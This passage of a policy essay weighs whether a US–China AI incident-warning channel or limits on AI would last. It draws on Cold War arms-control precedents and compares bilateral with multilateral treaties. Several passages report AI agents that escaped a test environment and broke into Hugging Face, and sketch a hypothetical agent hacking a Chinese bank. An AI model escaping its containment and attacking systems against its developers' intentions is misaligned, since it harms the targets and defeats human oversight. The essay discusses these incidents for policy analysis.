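The most important difference, in Thornton's view, is that Washington and Moscow made their agreements during détente, a phase of improving relations. The hotline is an exception because it predates détente, which is usually dated from about 1969. Ashford's *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals* (2021) traces confidence-building measures to the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and China Focus' *Finding Firmer Ground* likewise finds that serious work on nuclear risks began only after the Cuban crisis. But Thornton is right about most of the other measures. Of the eight US–Soviet measures, three date from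 1971 to 1973 and four from 1987 to 1989, and the two governments signed none in the years between, when relations were worse.

Good relations therefore seem to matter much more for signing an agreement than for keeping it in force. The four measures signed by 1973 survived the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and all eight have so far survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. US–China relations are warmer than when Thornton wrote, with three meetings between Trump and Xi from May to November 2026. This is a better time than most for the two governments to settle the details of the AI channel.

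Thornton's second difference is parity. The Cold War rivals had similar arsenals, and their ships and aircraft met all over the world. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and most of the worrying encounters between their forces happen near China's coast. Parity helps explain why Washington and Moscow could agree to cap their missiles in 1972, but it can't explain why they agreed to the hotline in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

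The United States and China are close in the capability of their AI models but far apart in computing power. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came to the best American models. But Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent.

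That gap would be a serious obstacle to a limit on AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of development that leaves it permanently in second place. Kimmel sees the same attitude in China's nuclear build-up, where Beijing appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while behind. An article from NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, claims instead that Beijing wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. China Books Review's *Before parity* treats the American lead as a reason to hurry, because Washington has little time to shape the rules before China catches up.

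These writers disagree about whether Beijing would sign a limit, but the channel for AI warnings doesn't include one. A government can use a warning about a runaway AI system whether it is ahead or behind. The channel does depend on each side fearing something from the other's models. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. China has reason to worry too. In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, expects such accidents to cross borders sooner or later, and expects Beijing to want answers from Washington if a Chinese company is the victim. Beijing believes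 that safety rules at sea mostly protect Americans, but it may find a channel for AI warnings more useful.

Karson and Koh count on this shared fear to keep China from demanding concessions in return for taking part. They see signs of it in a US executive order on advanced AI, which Anthropic's Mythos model helped prompt, and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

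Thornton's third point is that both Cold War rivals wanted to spend less on weapons, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing does now. That is a good reason to doubt they will agree to cut AI development. Kahl notes that American technology companies plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and energy. But the United States and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline that saved them little or no money, and signed an Incidents at Sea agreement that left both navies free to grow.

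The last difference, secrecy, is the most troubling for an AI channel. China's defence relies partly on keeping others unsure of what capabilities it has and how it would respond, especially over Taiwan, and Beijing worries that more openness would make Washington bolder. Lonergan quotes Bessent as saying that the September proposal was meant to move "from opaque to more transparency". Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the Chinese state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned before the talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

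The Soviet Union was also secretive. After the Chernobyl nuclear power plant exploded in April 1986, Moscow made no public announcement for more than two days, and by then Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. The hotline and the naval rules survived this secrecy because they required almost no disclosure. A useful AI warning would have to describe what a model did and perhaps how it got past its safeguards, which would reveal the model's abilities and weaknesses. Beijing could stay in the arrangement for years and still decide, each time an incident occurred, that it was safer to say nothing. Thornton's objection is therefore a reason to lower the estimated chance that the arrangement would be used, but it hardly affects the chance that it would formally survive.

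### A collision at sea and an AI incident

If an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate collided, both crews would feel the impact, know where they were and see the other ship's flag, and each navy could radio orders to its captain. But if an AI agent under test at a California company got onto the internet and started breaking into a Chinese bank, the bank's staff would notice an intrusion but couldn't tell who was behind it. The company might not yet know that its agent had escaped, and American officials would know only what the company told them.

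In the second case, a warning works only if the company notices and reports the problem, officials in Washington decide to pass it on, and officials in Beijing believe it and act. If each of these three steps succeeds 80 percent of the time (an invented figure), the warning works in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of cases. Navies do not rely on a company for the first step because they own the ships.

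The biggest difference from the Cold War is that private companies own the technology. Asia Society describes AI as the first technology of such importance to be driven by private firms rather than governments. It also finds that in both countries the officials who understand the models best have little authority, while those with authority can't evaluate the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would help run the American side of Karson and Koh's plan, depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic.

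Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are recent and uneven. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California now requires reports of critical safety incidents and that New York has set a deadline of about 72 hours. That is too slow for an attack in progress, and the state government would still have to pass the report to the federal officials who run the channel.

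The next difficulty is telling an accident from an attack. Xiao warns that a government with little time and little trust could mistake a technical failure for a hostile act and retaliate. Karson and Koh would sensibly keep clearly hostile acts by states out of the channel, but a government receiving a warning can't be sure whether the incident was hostile. An attacker could also claim that its software had malfunctioned. Ship collisions cause disputes too, though both governments would at least agree that one had happened. According to another article in War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about the cause, particularly in waters that China claims.

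AI incidents may also unfold faster than officials can respond. A call on the US–China defence link requires 48 hours' notice, and a text message would help only if the people on duty already had permission to send it.

Finally, the two governments have no agreed definition of an AI incident. Karson and Koh suggest defining it as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is hacked or misused, putting lives or property at risk on a scale that calls for an emergency response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Officials could disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face counted under this definition. IAPS calls it the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions, but it isn't obvious that the attack endangered life or property on a large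 scale. A lower threshold would catch more early warnings but also produce more false alarms.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that a threshold works only if someone has the data to tell whether an event has crossed it. They would also count patterns of smaller incidents, which may not be visible to any single company. By contrast, the Incidents at Sea negotiators could leave the minimum distance between ships unsettled because the crews could judge danger for themselves.

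Military AI is closer to the naval precedent because armed forces own their drones and other forces can often see them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US–China competition.

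### What former negotiators expect

Before the September summit, Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. Each person rated twelve possible topics for a US–China AI dialogue from 1 to 5 on how likely government talks were to make meaningful progress and on how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks.

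Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful about achieving it. They were less optimistic than the unofficial group about almost every topic, and put only two above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, which anyone may use and change.

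When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- controls on what models can do in biology
- dangers from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The sample is too small for fine distinctions. If one of the six unofficial participants changed a rating from 1 to 5, that group's average would move by two thirds of a point. Kimmel found the former officials through personal contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so neither group is a random sample of its profession. No serving officials from either country took part. The gap between the groups may come from experience, since the former officials had watched many talks fail, but people who join unofficial dialogues probably also started out more hopeful.

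The survey measured whether talks could make progress, so it provides little evidence of how long an agreement would last. Its results fit the US–Soviet record, in which the two sides found it easier to work on reducing dangers that neither wanted than on limiting their own strength.

### Talking without signing, and working in parallel

In May 2026, shortly before the Beijing summit, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, urged Washington to talk but sign nothing. It gave two warnings from history. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, but Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began building freely, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while party to the Biological Weapons Convention. R Street expects both problems to be worse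 with AI, because no measure of AI is as easy to check as a battleship's tonnage, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it.

The argument is persuasive against limits that nobody can verify. The biological weapons example is weaker than it looks, because the United States had given up its own weapons before the convention existed. R Street also praises the Cold War hotline as the right kind of engagement, but the hotline was set up by a signed agreement. That agreement and the Incidents at Sea agreement show that governments can agree in writing to a channel without accepting any limit on their weapons. A short written text could settle who staffs the AI channel and what counts as an incident, without restricting American companies.

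Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects the most important decisions to be made inside each country. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each government would reduce the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two would meet to exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities and to learn how seriously the other takes a given risk. Brookings similarly recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that requires no negotiation. As a rule of thumb for what to share, Sheehan suggests that Americans should probably want even an adversary to use a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

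The approach does not depend on trust. An American official can't verify a Chinese promise to test for some danger, but can usually tell in conversation whether the other side has thought hard about it. Sheehan would reject a Chinese offer of safety measures made only in exchange for looser controls on chips, because a government that acts on safety as a favour to another will do so half-heartedly. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough if the technology becomes more dangerous.

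Locks on nuclear weapons are the closest Cold War parallel to Sheehan's plan, since each country fitted them to its own weapons for its own reasons. Countries can continue this kind of work after talks end. If the dialogue lapsed in 2028 but both countries kept testing their models at home, part of Sheehan's plan would have succeeded, though a forecaster would still have to record the September arrangement as a failure.

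## Can an agreement between two states hold when others can build advanced AI?

Sheehan's plan would make American and Chinese AI safer at home, but it can't control models that a company in a third country has built or that anyone can download. Any agreement between only two parties has this limitation, though how much it matters depends on the agreement's purpose. Outsiders hardly affect a channel for warnings, but they could ruin a limit on what countries build or share. That is the best argument for basing forecasts on the broad conventions.

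### How outsiders undermine a limit

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to hold their companies' models at today's level, and a third country that has not signed has one eighth of the computing power used to train those models. If better methods each year halve the computing power needed to reach that level (an invented rate), the third country reaches it in three years and then passes it. The United States and China would fall behind by staying in the agreement, so each would have a reason to leave long before its tenth year.

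Limits on weapons have had the same problem. The United States left the INF Treaty partly because of China and the ABM Treaty partly because of North Korea, though neither country was a party to either treaty.

A multilateral convention can bind states that a two-state agreement leaves out, but only if they join. Five of Russia's neighbours left the ban on anti-personnel mines because Russia had never joined it. For AI, too, the number of members matters less than whether every country able to build the most capable models joins.

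Limits on AI models can also fail in a way that limits on missiles can't, because models can be copied. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and alter it, and no government can recall the copies. An agreement on the spread of dangerous models could still prevent later releases, but it couldn't contain a model whose weights were already public when it took effect.

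Chinese companies have published many such models. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), developers around the world increasingly build on them because they perform well and cost little or nothing. In March 2026 the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. User preference is a poor measure of dangerous abilities, but the gap is small enough that keeping American models secret would not stop others from getting strong models.

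A model's size still limits who can run it. Kimi K3, the downloadable Chinese model whose quality shocked Silicon Valley, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Few individuals own the hardware to run a model that large, but companies, small states and well-funded criminal groups could buy or rent that hardware.

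### What the two powers still control

Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and the two countries have most of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports United Nations panel figures showing that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent, and all other countries have 10 percent. Kahl's estimate, which counts computing power by the companies that control it, leaves about 20 percent for other countries. On both estimates, no third country is close to either the United States or China.

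This makes a two-country agreement on training plausible for a few years. It does much less to stop the spread of models companies have already trained, since copying weights takes almost no computing power. The US and China could still agree to stop their own companies from publishing the most dangerous models and to help them guard the rest against theft. That would work as long as nobody else could train equivalent models.

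The two powers might also restrain countries outside the agreement, because most of those countries depend on American or Chinese chip designers. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group with 24 signatories that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. But Fudan University argues that American controls are losing reach abroad, and Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41 percent of shipments within China in 2025. The pressure would work only if both powers took part, because otherwise a country that Washington refused to supply could eventually buy Chinese chips.

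An incident channel between the United States and China can work regardless of who else can build advanced AI. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank, the two governments can exchange warnings whether or not France or India has a strong model. The spread of AI development to other countries tempts governments to leave an agreement that limits AI, but it gives them more reason to keep a channel open. In Ruhl's example, a runaway system from a third country threatens both powers. The channel's weakness in that case is that it would not include the country the system came from.

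### Blum's comparison of the two forms

In *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, Blum (2008) argues that diplomats and lawyers often choose between bilateral and multilateral treaties by political instinct. People who want a stronger international community favour treaties open to all, while people who worry about national sovereignty prefer to deal with one partner at a time. Blum thinks both camps misjudge how the treaties work. Blum compares only formal treaties and does not discuss AI, but the reasoning also applies to AI agreements.

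To judge whether an agreement would be effective, Blum asks how few states could achieve its purpose. Two were enough for the Cold War arms treaties because Britain, France and China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and the Soviet Union. Extra negotiators can make a treaty worse, since each wants something and some will never join. The United States, for example, weakened the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court during negotiations and then stayed out of the court. After ten years, a convention on shared rivers had only 15 of the 35 ratifications it needed, while neighbouring countries had made hundreds of separate deals about particular rivers.

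A deal can also have too few members. In 1959, Egypt and Sudan divided the waters of the Nile between themselves without taking account of the eight other countries in its basin. Their treaty and others like it now make a wider settlement harder to reach.

Compliance depends on what each state could gain by cheating. Blum distinguishes coordination, where no state gains by breaking the common rule, from cooperation, where each state does best by cheating while the others comply. Allocating radio frequencies is a coordination problem, so it suits a treaty among many states. Limiting arms is a cooperation problem, for which two states can monitor each other more easily and respond directly to a violation, while a multilateral treaty relies more on reputation and on any monitoring body it creates. Blum concludes that nobody can say in general whether states comply better with bilateral or multilateral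 treaties, because hardly anyone has compared them systematically.

Two states can also revise a treaty more easily. Amending a convention normally requires the consent of every member the change would bind, which makes conventions stable but slow to adapt. This is a serious drawback for AI, because members would have to keep lowering any limit set as an amount of computing power as training methods improved.

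A treaty's legitimacy depends partly on how well it represents the people it affects. Multilateral conventions give small states and campaign groups a voice, although Blum points out that the campaign groups are unelected. Bilateral treaties are closer to the citizens of the two countries, provided those citizens can hold their governments to account, but they may ignore harm to everyone else. Blum gives the example of Togo, which has no space programme but has a reasonable interest in what other countries do in outer space. Giving every affected country a seat would make most negotiations unmanageable, so choosing which countries to include is a political decision.

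Applied to three possible AI deals, the comparison gives different answers.

| Deal | States needed for it to work | Temptation to cheat | Outsiders' claim to a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The United States and China | Low, apart from the wish to hide embarrassing failures | Weak, since warnings harm nobody |
| Protocol against the spread of dangerous models | Every state whose developers can build one | Moderate, since publishing models wins users abroad | Strong, since others would lose access |
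| Limit on training | Every state able to exceed the limit | High, since a cheat could take the lead | Strong, since the limit could lock in the leaders' advantage |

Of the three deals, the channel is the least affected by other countries building advanced AI. The US and China are nearly enough to make the other two work now, but that becomes less true with each new country that can train a leading model. A forecaster could reasonably rely on bilateral precedents for the first few years of a training limit and give the multilateral conventions more weight later, when the agreement could probably survive only by adding members.

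The protocol against spread would require China to give up more than the United States. Fudan University notes that Chinese software tools and cloud services may spread along with Chinese open models, so Beijing would give up commercial influence as well as downloads. American companies also publish open models, but their best-known models are closed. Fudan University interprets Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors as a way to move the talks from rivalry to a shared threat. Agreement would be easier on that basis, but China would still have the heavier obligation.

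### Two-power drafts that became global treaties

Bilateral and multilateral arms control overlap, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the text of the conventions that other states later joined. They submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva on 24 August 1967, leaving blank the article on inspections, on which they had not yet agreed. States without nuclear weapons then won several changes, including the nuclear powers' promise in the body of the treaty to negotiate towards disarmament, and a first term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. But the treaty kept the division between states with and without nuclear weapons that the two powers wanted.

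The Biological Weapons Convention had a similar origin. In 1969, Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons that would let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. On 5 August 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that left complaints to the Security Council, where each could veto an investigation. This weakness suited both countries, and it remained in the finished convention despite the treaty's wide membership.

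The United States and the Soviet Union made their own deal on chemical weapons while global negotiations were still going on. At Jackson Hole in September 1989, they agreed to exchange data on their stocks and visit each other's sites. On 1 June 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord to stop producing chemical weapons, cut each country's stock to 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002 and allow inspections. The accord's full title mentioned helping to bring about a global ban. It never entered into force, but the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and required members to destroy all their chemical weapons. The accord had shown that the owners of the two largest stockpiles would accept destruction and inspection. It probably made the convention easier to finish, though the end of the Cold War helped both agreements.

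Blum gives other examples of bilateral and multilateral agreements working together. At the 1944 Bretton Woods conference on the world's monetary system, the economist John Maynard Keynes thought the real negotiation was between the United States and Britain, and the other delegations could only accept or refuse the result. Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants before either had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they kept these inspections, which were stricter than the treaty's, after joining. Bilateral deals can also make a multilateral agreement harder to reach. Countries have signed some 2,000 bilateral treaties on foreign investment, and Blum doubts that a global one is still feasible.

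Evidence that superpower agreements are useful precedents is therefore not evidence against multilateral treaties, or vice versa. The long American and Russian membership of the multilateral treaties partly shows two governments keeping terms they wrote themselves, and it shows less about how a great power treats rules drafted by others. China's record is different evidence, because it had no part in writing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and joined in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. If China helped write an AI treaty, its position would be closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1967, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was being drafted, than to its own in 1992.

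Classifying each case as either bilateral or multilateral can also hide what happened to it. The 1990 chemical accord was a bilateral limitation agreement that never took effect. Adding it to the ten main agreements between Washington and Moscow would lower the share of signed agreements that lasted ten years from 60 to 55 percent. Yet the two countries destroyed their chemical weapons under a multilateral convention that served the same purpose more thoroughly. A forecaster would record a failure by counting only the accord, but would miss how the convention came about by leaving the accord out.

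If an AI deal might change form, a forecaster can draw on both bilateral and multilateral precedents by estimating the deal's chance of lasting in each form and weighting the estimates by how likely each form is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protocol between the two powers has a 30 percent chance of becoming a broad convention. The chance that both powers are still bound after ten years is 85 percent if it does and 70 percent if it stays bilateral. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.70, or about 75 percent.

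### The broad AI instruments of 2026

Several broad instruments on AI already exist, and the United States and China have taken opposite positions on most of them.

| Instrument | What it does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Sets binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signed in September 2024, has not ratified | Has not signed |
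| UN scientific panel | Assesses evidence on AI | Voted against appointing its members | Voted for appointing them |
| UN Global Dialogue | Brings all UN members together to talk | Took part at working level | Took part |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promotes access to AI and technical cooperation | Not a member | Founding member and host |

The Council of Europe (2026) calls its convention the first legally binding international treaty on making the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention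 on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member, so all three are still needed.

The convention also lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". This fits the common view, which Blum reports, that treaties among many states tend to set loose standards so that more states will sign. Since companies build the leading models, the convention would do little to prevent dangerous development even if the US and China both ratified it.

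The UN's 40-expert scientific panel has no power over governments. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise the evidence.

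The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The American representative, an adviser from the White House science office, stressed adoption and economic growth. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Bessent, by contrast, said the United States would build its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University.

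China has meanwhile created its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and eight more soon followed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. WAICO is open to any state and has a decision-making council and a secretariat. Its priorities are helping poorer countries gain access to AI, matching suppliers with users and supporting the UN's work. None of these priorities limits what members may build. SESEC notes that most members have little AI technology of their own, and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards.

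Georgia is the only country that is both on the Shanghai organisation's list and a signatory to the Council of Europe convention. So neither the organisation nor the convention is a ready-made framework for a US–China deal that other countries could join. The UN includes nearly every country, but the UN can do little more than host discussions because Trump opposes global regulation.

Wider membership would also require concessions. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The states that gave up nuclear weapons in 1968 were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. Countries asked to accept limits on AI would probably want access to models and chips in return, and that access could enable more of them to train the models the limits were meant to prevent. The Global Dialogue, where governments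 could discuss such a bargain, has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.
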